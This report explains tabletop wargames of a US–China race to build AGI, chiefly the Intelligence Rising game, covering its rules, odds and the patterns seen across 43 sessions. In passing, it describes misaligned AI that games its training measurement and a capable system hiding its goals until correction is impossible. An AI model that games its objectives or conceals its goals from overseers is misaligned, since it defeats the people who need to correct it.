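# Tabletop wargames of a US–China AI race, and the case for binding agreements

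## What a tabletop exercise is, and what counts as an AI race

A tabletop exercise is a role-play in which people act as governments or firms and make decisions in turns, and a facilitator tells them the results. It is a kind of wargame. Armed forces have long used wargames to train officers, and analysts had applied them to nuclear catastrophe by the 1960s. Since 2017, researchers, think tanks and at least one White House team have used tabletop exercises to simulate a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a skilled person.

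The best documented of these games is Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 sessions of the game and concluded that good futures almost always required coordination between companies or states that by default have strong incentives to compete. A bolder claim is that if the rivals never settle a race by agreement, it tends to have no winner, so both sides should want a binding agreement on safe development. An agreement is binding in this sense if a breach would probably be discovered and would leave the violator worse off. How far the games support the bolder claim depends on how they work and on what "race" and "winner" mean.

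### Tabletop exercises among other wargames

Wargames range from decision games, which take an hour or two, to full-scale wargames, which run for several days and sometimes for more than a week. In a decision game, a facilitator gives the players a written situation, asks what they would do, and then questions them about their reasons. The British used such games in the Second World War. The players' decisions usually don't affect the scenario and serve only to inform the discussion. When decisions do have consequences, the designers have generally written them in advance, as in a Choose Your Own Adventure book. A full-scale wargame can take a year or longer to plan and needs a small staff of facilitators, adjudicators and note-takers, but it models complicated interactions better than any shorter format.

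The tabletop exercise falls between the two. It lasts long enough for a team's early choices to hurt it in later turns, but still fits into a working day. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count almost 200 hours of play over their 43 games, or about four and a half hours each. One facilitator can often run the exercise alone. Many tabletop exercises lose detail, however, because they simplify situations that would take a full-scale wargame to model faithfully.

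In a tabletop exercise, the players talk, write down orders, and wait to hear what happened. Nobody moves a real ship or trains a real AI model. The word "exercise" can mislead because wargamers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States use it for drills in which a command post works with real equipment and ships, which they do not usually count as wargames.

### Adjudication

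Wargamers call the process of deciding what happens in a game "adjudication". Suppose the Chinese team secretly orders the theft of an American company's best model. Someone has to decide whether the theft succeeds, whether the Americans notice, and how many months of work it saves. In the simplest games, the facilitator just decides. In others, the facilitator sets a probability and rolls dice, or uses a table that compares the resources each side holds and has committed to the action (a "matrix game"). Where players might doubt the facilitator's fairness, the organisers can give the job to a white cell, which is one or more people who take part only as adjudicators.

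All of these methods leave room for judgement. Even when dice decide the outcome, a person chose the odds. If a designer believes that six in ten hurriedly built AI systems would be dangerous, about that share will turn out dangerous in the game, and repeating the game won't show whether the figure is right. The players' choices are therefore observations of how people behave under pressure, but the consequences of those choices mostly reflect what the adjudicator already believed.

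### Four purposes of policy games

A game's purpose also matters. Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of the Center for Gaming at the think tank RAND, has described four types of game that can inform policy, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise them. The examples from an AI race are illustrations.

- In a system exploration game, the organisers draw out experts' mental models of a problem and of how it may develop. They might seat a chip engineer next to a diplomat and see what each expects to happen once a laboratory hands its research over to AI.
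- In an alternative conditions game, they change the setting and compare the decisions. Two groups could play the same race, one with inspectors who can count the rival's chips and one without.
- In an innovation game, they look for options that break with the status quo, such as a form of agreement that no government has yet proposed.
- In an evaluation game, they judge what the players do against a standard, for instance whether a team playing the White House consulted its allies before it acted.

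To test whether agreements make a race safer, one would want the alternative conditions design, in which many groups play and only the agreement varies. A system exploration game can reveal a danger that nobody had considered, but it gives little idea of how often that danger would arise in reality. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* similarly advises officials that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused questions tend to produce more specific hypotheses. Those hypotheses still need to be tested by other means.

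Intelligence Rising only partly fits Bartels's scheme. All four types in the scheme involve collecting data for policy, but the game's designers built it mainly to teach. They still consider it useful for exploring possible futures, because players can try almost anything.

### Games about AI, and games with AI in them

Reports of "AI wargames" cover at least three different activities. One is a game about an AI race, in which teams playing governments and companies compete to build the most advanced system. The teams divide up researchers, chips and money, and the game centers on what they do when one of them gets close.

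In a wargame about a conflict over Taiwan, players command forces that may use AI as equipment, such as autonomous drones or targeting software. Such a conflict also matters to an AI race because Taiwan is central to the supply of advanced chips. In Intelligence Rising, teams sometimes used force before the final stage of the game, mostly over Taiwan, which could interrupt the supply of semiconductors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that these episodes were common but did not determine how games ended.

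Some researchers also use language models as players, in crises that may not involve AI. The results are evidence of how the models behave, but provide little evidence of how a president or chief executive would behave.

### AGI, misalignment and racing

Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines AGI as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. The best models of 2026 arguably already meet that definition. "Almost any intellectual task" is a higher bar, and it is closer to the AGI in the race games, since their drama depends on a system that could replace most skilled workers, including AI researchers.

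A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding results they can measure, rather than writing in goals line by line, and a system may learn to maximise the measurement instead of achieving what they cared about. Misalignment is different from misuse, where a dangerous system does what its owner wants, such as helping to attack a neighbouring country. A misaligned AGI might act against both the owner and the neighbour, so it matters greatly to the question of who wins. CNAS lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control among five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between Washington and Beijing, along with economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities and the political effects that follow.

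In this report, a race is a situation in which two or more parties want to reach the same capability and each sets its pace partly in response to the others. Two countries could both build AI quickly for their own reasons without racing. In a race, a three-month safety test sets a country back three months relative to its rival, which gives each side a reason to shorten the test regardless of whether it is worthwhile.

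Whether China is racing towards AGI in this sense is debatable. CNAS describes its approach as a messy and still-developing mix. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never. If that is right, a game that gives both teams the same goal makes the contest look more symmetrical than it is. Even so, a mistaken belief can start a race, because if Washington speeds up thinking that Beijing is racing, Beijing has a new reason to speed up too.

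### Three senses of winning

"Winning the AI race" may mean arriving first, gaining a lasting advantage, or ending up better off than if there had been no race. A country can achieve one of these without achieving the others.

Defining victory as being first to reach AGI assumes there is a finish line, but CNAS warns that the emergence of AGI might be neither a discrete event nor an observable one. Two governments could then disagree in good faith about who is ahead, or about whether anyone has finished.

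CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would need to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence by finding valuable tasks that it does more cheaply than the alternatives, and this might not always work. A state could also lose its lead if a rival copied or stole the technology. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, and China could make the same preparations. The main counterargument is that AGI could itself do AI research, so a lead of a few months might grow before the rival had time to copy anything. Nobody has yet been able to test this with AGI.

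The claim that nobody wins has to be read in the third sense of "win", because one of the two states will usually develop the technology first and may well end up stronger than its rival. The claim is that even this state would have done better if the two had developed the technology on agreed terms instead of racing.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the comparison turns on. Say that each state values development on agreed terms at 50 points, winning the race safely at 100, losing it to the rival at 20, and a disaster that ruins both at 0. Let *p* be a state's chance of coming first if there is no disaster, and *d* the chance of disaster. The race is then worth

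(1 − *d*) × (100*p* + 20(1 − *p*))

to that state. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of coming first. With no risk of disaster, the race is worth 84 points to the leader and 36 to the runner-up, so the leader should prefer to race and the runner-up should prefer the agreement. Only when the risk of disaster passes about 40 per cent does the leader do worse than 50 as well. If the two are level, each with a 50 per cent chance, the race is worth 60 points to both when it is safe, and both lose by it once the risk passes about 17 per cent.

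So "nobody wins" is not true of all races. In this example, whether it holds depends on how likely disaster is, how bad it would be to come second, and how evenly matched the competitors are. The claim is also about expected outcomes, so a state that took a bad gamble could still get lucky and come out ahead.

### The balance in late 2026

The best public US and Chinese models are fairly close in capability, but the United States has far more computing power. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long after publicly available proprietary models the leading models with downloadable weights reached the same scores. On December 3, 2026, the strongest downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. That comparison leaves out Chinese models with closed weights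 and any models that laboratories in either country have not released. Other measurements show a wider gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, reported that an earlier Kimi model achieved the most severe kind of software break-in on none of 41 test tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the capacity of about 81,000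 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and to remain well behind until at least 2030. China is therefore close enough to be a serious runner-up, and it has reason to fear that its position will get worse.

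## How the Intelligence Rising game works

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which four to twelve people play the governments of the United States and China and two leading technology companies. Each turn stands for two years. The teams negotiate and then commit to their orders without seeing anyone else's. Play normally continues until a team builds radically transformative AI (RTAI), the game's top level of technology, which includes AGI. *Intelligence Rising*, the game's page at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, defines RTAI as AI that could change most important aspects of life in practically irreversible ways.

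### From free-form role-play to a structured game

In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford tried an AI role-play with Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER. The game had three players and, by CSER's account, did not end well. Avin then developed the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) traces the game to a survey of methods for studying the future, in which role-play stood out as an important tool.

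For the first two years the game had almost no fixed rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events from this period, with between 3 and 70 participants. Players chose their own roles, which included presidents, generals, chief executives, campaigners and officials of the European Union or the United Nations. They could attempt anything they had time for. A game had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. Each turn began with negotiation, followed by private actions, public actions and a "world update" from the facilitator. The facilitator decided what each action caused, sometimes using a random number generator.

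In one Cambridge game, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The closing update described the world in 2035. Unemployment was 17.1 per cent, though a universal basic income kept most people content. China was preparing to settle 10,000 people on Mars. Someone had built AGI, and sources were between 25 and 75 per cent confident that it was safe.

The designers wanted players to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thinks the real actor has a 10 per cent chance of doing. This is a sensible way to get surprises into a game, since a player who always picks the most likely move will produce a much more orderly history than the real world does.

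The free-form game's results depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of the world, and sessions varied too much for anyone to find patterns in them. So in September 2019 the designers and a wider group of collaborators spent five days at FHI building a structured version. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list its main features as four set teams, simultaneous moves, two policy actions per turn, a technology tree and numerical scores for each team's resources. CSER adds that fixed rules made sessions more consistent and let people with less expertise run them.

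After a second workshop at FHI in February 2020, the designers moved the game online and began testing that version in April. They added victory conditions and "concerns", and simplified the technology tree and the handling of unusual actions. All 43 games in the published analysis took place after these changes, between September 2020 and July 2024. In-person play resumed in 2022.

### Four teams and simultaneous moves

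The 2019 version had eight roles in four teams. The American team consisted of the president and the secretary of defense, and the Chinese team of the president and the minister of national defense. The other two teams were Google's parent company Alphabet and the Chinese technology company Tencent, each with a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. Players received a sheet about their organisation and another about their character.

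Separating companies from governments lets players explore questions that a two-player game would miss, such as whether Washington can control Alphabet and who pays for the damage that a national champion causes. But having only one company per country removes domestic competition. In reality, an American laboratory that slows down has to worry about other American laboratories as well as Chinese ones. Facilitators have sometimes restored this pressure by running other companies themselves, which continue their research whatever the teams agree. Smaller countries and the public appear only if the facilitator brings them in, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on powerful actors is a limitation.

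All four teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. A team can promise restraint during the negotiation and write down the opposite a few minutes later. The designers in effect assume that rivals cannot watch each other closely enough to react in time. This is a strong assumption with two-year turns, because a real government would notice some things, such as a huge new data centre, well before two years had passed. Simultaneous moves encourage teams to guard against the worst a rival might be doing.

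### Two policy actions and one possible secret

Each team has two open-ended policy actions per turn. A government might tax a company, impose tariffs, propose a treaty or blockade an island. A company might lobby, buy a competitor or poach staff. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the result of this limit an "attention economy". The assumption is that leaders run out of attention before they run out of things to do, which seems right for a president. The limit forces players to set priorities. For example, an American team that uses both actions on a crisis over Taiwan has none left for regulating AI that turn.

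The players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, require at least one of the two actions to be public. The other may be secret. Teams can also do research in private. The designers included this option to see when people would hide a project and how others would respond if they suspected one. These rules assume that a state or company can keep a major AI programme secret for a while. They encourage espionage and make a team's promise hard to trust even when the team is keeping it.

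### Powers, budget and dice

Each team has scores for three kinds of power and for its budget.

- Hard power pays for military action.
- Soft power shapes public opinion, attracts researchers, influences world events and helps to pass laws.
- Cyber power is for hacking other teams and for defending against their attacks.
- The budget can strengthen any of these powers, hire talent or buy influence.

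A team puts some of its power or money behind an action, and the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice. A five or a six is a success, so each die has a one in three chance. If *n* is the number of dice, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (2/3)^*n*

For difficult actions a facilitator could ask for two successes. The calculated chances are as follows.

| Dice | At least one success | At least two successes |
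|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% |
| 6 | 91% | 65% |

If a project needs only one success, the first few dice matter most, so a team with six does better to split them between two projects than to put them all on one. Three dice give each project a 70 per cent chance, compared with 91 per cent for six dice on a single project. Splitting the dice is much less attractive if a project needs two successes, because three dice then succeed only 26 per cent of the time. The facilitator's choice of difficulty therefore affects whether players experiment broadly or rush towards one goal.

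The scores make very different things comparable. For example, China's influence in Africa and its influence over its own researchers would both count as soft power. This makes the game playable, and it encourages players to think of power as a stock they can build up and spend. It also lets everyone at the table see who is ahead, which is rarely so clear in international politics.

### The technology tree

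Besides taking policy actions, each team allocates "AI talent", which represents its researchers. In the 2019 version, each unit of talent on a project gives one die. Talent can go into research, which unlocks new technologies, or into development, which turns a known technology into something useful.

The slides show three sample cards. General Language Model, a technology, gives the team that discovers it one more unit of talent. It unlocks a product, Prompt Continuation, worth one point of budget, and a capability, Automated Propaganda, worth one point of soft power. A team that does well in research therefore gets more researchers and money, and can do more research next turn.

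This feedback is the main reason that governments fall behind unless they act. The companies have the talent and the products, so their position improves as play goes on, while a government has to spend one of its two actions on hiring, regulating or taking over a laboratory. The designers assume that AI will shift power towards whoever builds it. The rule encourages government players to step in early rather than wait to see how the technology turns out.

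Players explore the technologies in a fixed order, with earlier ones unlocking later ones. The original technology tree had many branches. Avin and colleagues found that the growing number of options could overwhelm players, who responded by choosing at random, settling for something good enough, or aiming for one distant technology. The later tree is simpler, with two lanes and four levels leading to RTAI at the top.

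A rough calculation shows how quickly teams can progress under these rules. Suppose a team stays in one lane and needs one success to clear each level. With four units of talent, it has an 80 per cent chance of success each turn, so it takes an average of five turns, or ten years of game time, to clear all four levels. Its chance of finishing within six turns is about 90 per cent. With only two units of talent, that chance falls to about 45 per cent. These are not the official odds, but with any similar odds, some team will probably reach the top before the session ends.

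The designers deliberately sped up the technology. Avin and colleagues explain that they doubted anyone could realistically play a politician of 2050 or 2100, thought role-play works best for large and uncertain changes, and wanted an engaging game. They also argued that decision-makers should practise now if transformative AI might come within decades. They recognised that experts disagreed about the timing, and they pointed out the game's bias in every debrief. Assuming such fast progress was bolder in 2020 than it is today, when general language models are ordinary products.

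According to the slides, a team must assign all of its talent every turn, though it can direct some of it to safety research. Players can therefore pause work on more powerful systems only by assigning their researchers to other projects.

### Stability, concerns and elections

AI also does damage in the game. The 2019 version had a "world chaos" score, which covered everything from AI's harmful side effects to the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality and climate change. In the slides, this has become a global stability score, and everyone loses if it reaches zero.

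A shared score like this creates a tragedy of the commons. If a product earns Tencent one point of budget but lowers the world's stability by one point, Tencent keeps the whole gain while all four teams bear the loss. This encourages teams to leave the repair of stability to others until the score gets low enough to frighten them. The rule assumes that the harms of AI add up and spill across borders, which is plausible for a financial crash or a war but less so for local unemployment.

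The designers later added "concerns". CSER does not define the term, but it most likely refers to specific problems that come with AI, such as propaganda or job losses. Naming these problems separately would give players something definite to address, whereas a single chaos score shows only that the world is getting worse.

The United States holds an election every two turns, which matches the four-year presidential term when turns last two years. An election can undo a policy that the American team spent several actions on. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, Gruetzemacher said that race conditions in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. The rule encourages Chinese players to discount American promises that might not outlast the president. The Chinese side has no equivalent event, so the game makes China's course steadier than America's, which may be unfair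 to both countries.

### Winning, losing and the safety roll

According to the slides, a team can win by leading the next highest team by three points in hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget for a full turn, or by safely developing a transformative technology. This can be AGI or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of specialised AI systems that together can do what a single AGI could.

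A lead in power has to last a full turn, so the other teams get one chance to reduce it. This encourages them to combine against the leader, and perhaps to attack. The rule also relies on the assumption that a big enough lead in one kind of power is decisive, though historically, naval strength and wealth have often failed to settle conflicts.

Everyone loses if stability runs out or if a team develops a transformative technology with insufficient safety measures. The safety roll, for which the facilitator used a ten-sided die in at least one game, determines whether a team's most advanced system is safe. Earlier safety work improves the odds, but players can't be certain from testing whether the system is safe.

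The designers treat safety as a single, irreversible gamble. Many AI developers would dispute this, because they would expect to release systems gradually and correct problems as they noticed them. But a sufficiently capable misaligned system might hide its goals until correction was no longer possible, and then a single roll would be a fair model. The designers' choice makes the endgame much more frightening than it would be if mistakes were small and reversible.

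The roll can reward haste. Suppose, with invented odds, that a team has a 4 in 10 chance of passing the safety roll now and a 6 in 10 chance after one more turn of safety work. Let *r* be the chance that a rival deploys its own system during that turn. Waiting gives the team a

0.6 × (1 − *r*)

chance of winning, which is better than 0.4 only if *r* is less than one in three. That is exactly the chance of success on a single die. If the rival needs one more success and has two dice, a team that cares only about winning should deploy at once, even though it will probably cause a disaster. A team that fears disaster more than defeat has a better reason to wait, provided that it trusts the rival's safety work.

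Under the game's victory conditions, a team that loses to a careful rival has failed to win, just as it would have if the world had ended. For a real state, coming second would usually be better than a disaster. The slides list no joint victory. Facilitators soften these incentives by asking players to act as their characters would. A player who takes that seriously will usually prefer second place to extinction, but a competitive player may not.

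### One turn, step by step

The following example uses the game's turn structure and its rule that a roll of five or six succeeds, but the scores, events and dice results are invented. The example also assumes that each point or unit of talent gives one die, that ordinary actions need one success, and that hostile actions need two. It is the fourth turn, and global stability is 5.

| Team | Hard | Soft | Cyber | Budget | AI talent |
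|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| China | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Alphabet | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tencent | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

1. **World update.** The facilitator announces that automated propaganda has disrupted an election in Europe. Alphabet has reached the second level of the technology tree, and Tencent the first.

2. **Negotiation.** The American president proposes that both countries publish all of their safety research. China's president agrees, on condition that Washington relaxes its limits on chip exports. The Americans say they will consider it. Meanwhile Alphabet's chief executive promises the American team to put "serious resources" into safety, and nobody asks how many.

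3. **Orders.** Every team writes down two actions and its allocation of talent. The United States publicly funds a safety institute with two points of budget, and secretly tries to break into Tencent's network with three points of cyber power. China publicly invites other countries to join the safety agreement, with two points of soft power. In secret, it uses three points of budget to lure researchers from Alphabet to Tencent. Alphabet advertises itself as a responsible employer and lobbies against new rules. It puts four units of talent into the third level of the tree and one into safety. Tencent launches a new assistant, buys a robotics company and puts all three of its units into reaching the second level. Both governments assign their own talent to safety research.

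4. **Resolution.** The American safety institute gets a five and a two, so it opens. The attack on Tencent gets a six, a three and a one, which is one success too few, and the facilitator rules that Tencent has found traces of an intruder but can't tell who it was. China's invitation fails. Its recruiters roll two sixes and a two, and one unit of talent moves to Tencent. Alphabet gets one five in four dice and reaches the third level, but its single safety die shows a two. Tencent's research fails. The facilitator resolves the remaining actions in the same way, and none of them changes the balance.

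5. **Consequences.** Alphabet's new technology puts many office workers out of a job, and the facilitator lowers stability from 5 to 4. An American election is due. The new president campaigned against sharing research with China, so the American players have to decide whether to keep an agreement that they proposed an hour earlier.

6. **Victory check.** China's cyber power is two points higher than anyone else's. One more point would give it a lead of three, and it would win if it held that lead for a full turn.

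Each team has acted reasonably from its own point of view, but the situation is now worse. Alphabet is one success away from RTAI and has made no progress on safety. It leads Tencent by two levels, and could spend the next turn on safety at little risk if it knew that. But as far as it knows, Tencent may have done some research in private. The American team now has reason to worry about both Alphabet's system and China's cyber power, and has only two actions to deal with them.

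Sessions fit about four to seven turns. The slides allow about half an hour for each, with ten minutes in the first round for players to get into character and agree on a strategy. When play ends, the facilitator reveals all hidden information. The players then judge how well they served their characters' goals, discuss what surprised them and record any rulings they disagreed with. This debrief lets players challenge the facilitator's assumptions, which matters because the facilitator decides so much of the game.

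### Later versions and evaluation

The game now comes in five forms: an online role-play, a tabletop role-play, an educational board game, a free-form role-play for large groups, and another for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity, has overseen it since 2022. By 2025 the companies in the game could include OpenAI and DeepSeek, and larger groups could add another, such as Google. Axios mentions an abbreviated game of about three hours, though Gruetzemacher told the outlet that attempts at a shorter version hadn't worked. The designers prefer to run the game in person because online players tend to lose interest or answer their emails.

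In 2023 the designers tried a version with a "policy tree". Players presumably unlocked policies from it, as they do technologies from the technology tree, and had less need to invent their own. The designers excluded games played with this version from the 43 they analysed, so the published findings come from games in which policy was open-ended.

Participants in a documentary of the same name play a wargame by another designer, Marc Warner, according to the film's listing, British Council's *Intelligence Rising* (2026).

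The designers evaluate sessions with surveys before and after play, observation during the game and the facilitators' assessments. In February 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described the evaluations with participants as forthcoming. Their analysis of the 43 games relies on what the facilitators remembered and concluded, and does not include the players' answers.

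## What happened in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

In a typical game of Intelligence Rising, the companies raced each other, the governments backed them, and the world became less stable until it reached a crisis in the last turn. A dice roll then usually decided the ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe this pattern in a study released as a preprint in October 2024 and published in *Futures* in February 2025. They relied on what three facilitators remembered and wrote down about their 43 games.

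### Who played, and what the facilitators recorded

Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk, and had 20 to 60 participants. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually with 8 to 12 players. These groups included seven university courses, seven think tanks or other non-profits, six student groups and four AI companies. About half of the 43 games were in the United Kingdom, seven were in the United States, eight were fully remote, and none was in China.

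Most players knew more about AI than the general public. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training for such work. At most four games had no experts.

The team encouraged facilitators to complete a form after each game, describing its main events from the opening to the endgame and rating the prominence of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. They did so for 17 games, or 40 per cent. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. For many of the others, facilitators had to rely on memory alone, and the oldest games had taken place almost four years earlier.

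Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not facilitated, organised the rest of the process. He gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each then separately answered three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recurred in the games, and how running the games had changed their own views. Finally, the three facilitators met, put their answers on virtual sticky notes, and sorted them into groups. The answers about recurring storylines and behaviours formed twelve groups.

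Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no table of outcomes and describe nearly all frequencies in words, so readers can't tell from their study how many games ended in disaster or how many China won.

| Event | How often it happened, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Companies race each other when all research is public | Almost always |
| States race through companies that they support | Most games |
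| States race each other directly | A large minority of games |
| The runner-up attacks to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
| A team uses nuclear weapons | A few games |
| China seizes Taiwan's chip plants | About a third of the most recent games |
| A team delays deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

"Quite a few" could mean eight games or twenty. The wording separates common events from rare ones, but it is too vague for estimating a probability. Gruetzemacher and colleagues group the patterns by theme and don't claim that every game followed the same course. But many of the patterns contribute to one another, and they are easiest to understand in the order in which they tended to appear.

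### Companies race and blocs form

When all research was public, each company could see how close the others were, and a race nearly always followed. The companies spent their actions recruiting researchers or poaching them from competitors, and preferred projects that would let them do more research later. "AI talent" included data and computing power as well as people. Alphabet might open laboratories in Europe and Africa to get more talent, while Tencent might recruit through its popular video games.

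At the same time, companies put much effort into convincing both governments, including the rival one, that AI safety was important. They mostly did this by talking during the negotiation phase, though they sometimes assigned researchers to safety or helped set up a joint safety organisation. Companies aiming for RTAI put most of their researchers into advancing the technology, and either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it. This strategy is understandable in a race, since everyone benefits if a company's system is safe, but only that company falls behind if it diverts researchers to safety.

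The governments rarely stayed out of the race. Most often they joined it through their companies, by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. The Chinese government and Tencent (or Baidu, which replaced it in some games) effectively became one team. Their players spent most turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate.

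The American government had to persuade its companies to cooperate, often by offering favourable regulation. American companies still acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. Autonomous weapons were a common source of tension. In quite a few games, the American companies agreed to build them in return for government resources, and they often did the work in secret.

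By the middle of a game, the blocs usually had joint organisations, such as an American industry group for AI safety. Towards the end, the Chinese government often nationalised its company. The American government more often formed a public-private partnership, in which the company frequently kept the final decision about deploying RTAI and the government provided military protection. This arrangement complicates any agreement between the two countries, because the American president who signs it may not control the system it covers.

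Some of the contrast between the countries came from how facilitators adjudicated nationalisation. They made an American nationalisation pass extra checks, such as a roll representing opposition in Congress or a contest of soft power representing the company's lawsuits, but treated nationalisation as acceptable in China. These assumptions are reasonable, but they mean that the Chinese bloc coordinated better partly because of the rules, although the players themselves chose to sit together.

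In some games, both governments largely left AI to the companies. This improved the American companies' chances of reaching RTAI first, since they had more talent. But they often failed to deal with safety, and China sometimes responded with violence.

### Theft makes leads insecure

Once a team had a lead, others tried to steal its secret algorithms or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Such theft was one of the most common events across all the games. Governments stole most often, but companies hacked each other too. Teams also used older methods, such as bribing a rival laboratory's employees.

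Late in the game, the bloc that led in AI surprisingly often trailed the other in cyber power. It then had AI worth stealing and might be unable to protect it. A laboratory and its government could pool their cyber power for defence, but the attacker could still succeed with a lucky roll of the dice. Many victims did not know they were at risk, and discovered in the last turns that several hours of successful research had also benefited their rival. A theft in the final turn was especially dangerous because it could create a second contender just as the first was about to deploy.

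Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that building up hard power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because armies grow in public, whereas teams can often build up cyber power in secret. Players also seemed to feel that hacking violated fewer norms than military force. If real governments feel the same way, they may be more willing to build up and use cyber power, even though it could be more destabilising.

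### Governments react late and stability falls

Government players usually reacted to problems that AI had already caused. In the first two turns, discussion tended to focus on data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, particularly in games played before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Later it moved to catastrophic risks, but some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were trying to automate large numbers of jobs or build RTAI. Many struggled to think of inventive policies. Even when a government took strong action on safety early, it sometimes turned to other issues in later turns.

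Governments fell behind, which is unsurprising given how fast companies grow under the rules. The more interesting result is that well-informed players usually didn't prevent it. Many of them studied AI governance or worked in it, yet they still reacted to the last product instead of preparing for the next one.

Global stability typically started at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Neglected harms from AI and hostile actions between the United States and China caused most of the decline. The score was dropping by about one point a turn, so a typical world had perhaps two or three turns left before it reached zero. Teams therefore approached RTAI with little room for another crisis.

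### Taiwan slows the race without ending it

Computing power often caused conflict. In about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team invaded Taiwan, mainly to get chips, and seized the factories of TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Western companies then had to rely on the few suitable factories elsewhere, which set them back considerably. China sometimes gained computing power if it could restart production. Chips became so important to the players that the designers, at a participant's request, created a separate mechanism for modelling them.

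Other Chinese teams blockaded the island or interrupted its exports. This slowed AI development but did not stop it, and it increased mistrust and instability. A blockade might give the runner-up some time but make the leader less willing to share information or wait. This helps explain why Taiwan came up so often but did not determine how games ended.

### American elections and a steadier China

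The facilitator decided American elections with a dice roll, taking account of factors such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. The American team was often preoccupied with elections, and sometimes used all its actions in the turn before a vote to improve its party's chances. AI was the deciding issue in only a few elections, all near the end of a game.

A change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive. The new president's team often abandoned the previous strategy, and other teams could no longer rely on American commitments. How disruptive the change was depended on how the players portrayed the new president, and the facilitators noticed that even American citizens found it hard to switch quickly from playing one party's president to playing the other's. The games are therefore weak evidence of what a particular party would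 do, but better evidence that an agreement is fragile if it depends on one president staying in office.

Players generally portrayed China as more predictable than the United States and at least as serious about safety. The Chinese team assigned its own researchers or Tencent's to safety work and discussed safety with American companies. In games that China won, teams had often reduced safety risks as far as they could. Players tended to portray the companies as less responsible than either government, especially in the endgame.

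The rules account for some of this steadiness. Most players on the Chinese team were also from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, so the team's behavior mainly shows what these players expected of Beijing. Over the years, however, the facilitators themselves became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, because they considered it far better than a global catastrophe.

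### The last turn

More than one team often achieved RTAI on the final turn. A company might have published an important discovery, a rival might have stolen it, or the facilitator might have ruled that someone else had found it independently. Each team then made its own safety roll, and a single unsafe system was enough to spoil the ending. If each of *n* teams has a chance *p* of passing, and the rolls are independent, the chance that all of them pass is

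*p*^*n*

If each team had a 60 per cent chance of passing, two teams would both pass 36 per cent of the time, and three teams would all pass only 22 per cent of the time. A careful team could therefore still share the consequences of another team's haste.

In other games, one bloc was clearly ahead and the runner-up attacked it. The attack was often a cyber operation to halt the leader's research or steal the result, and sometimes a military operation. In a few games, teams used nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military conflict never improved the endgame. Some rivals started negotiating at this point, but they were short of time and usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states.

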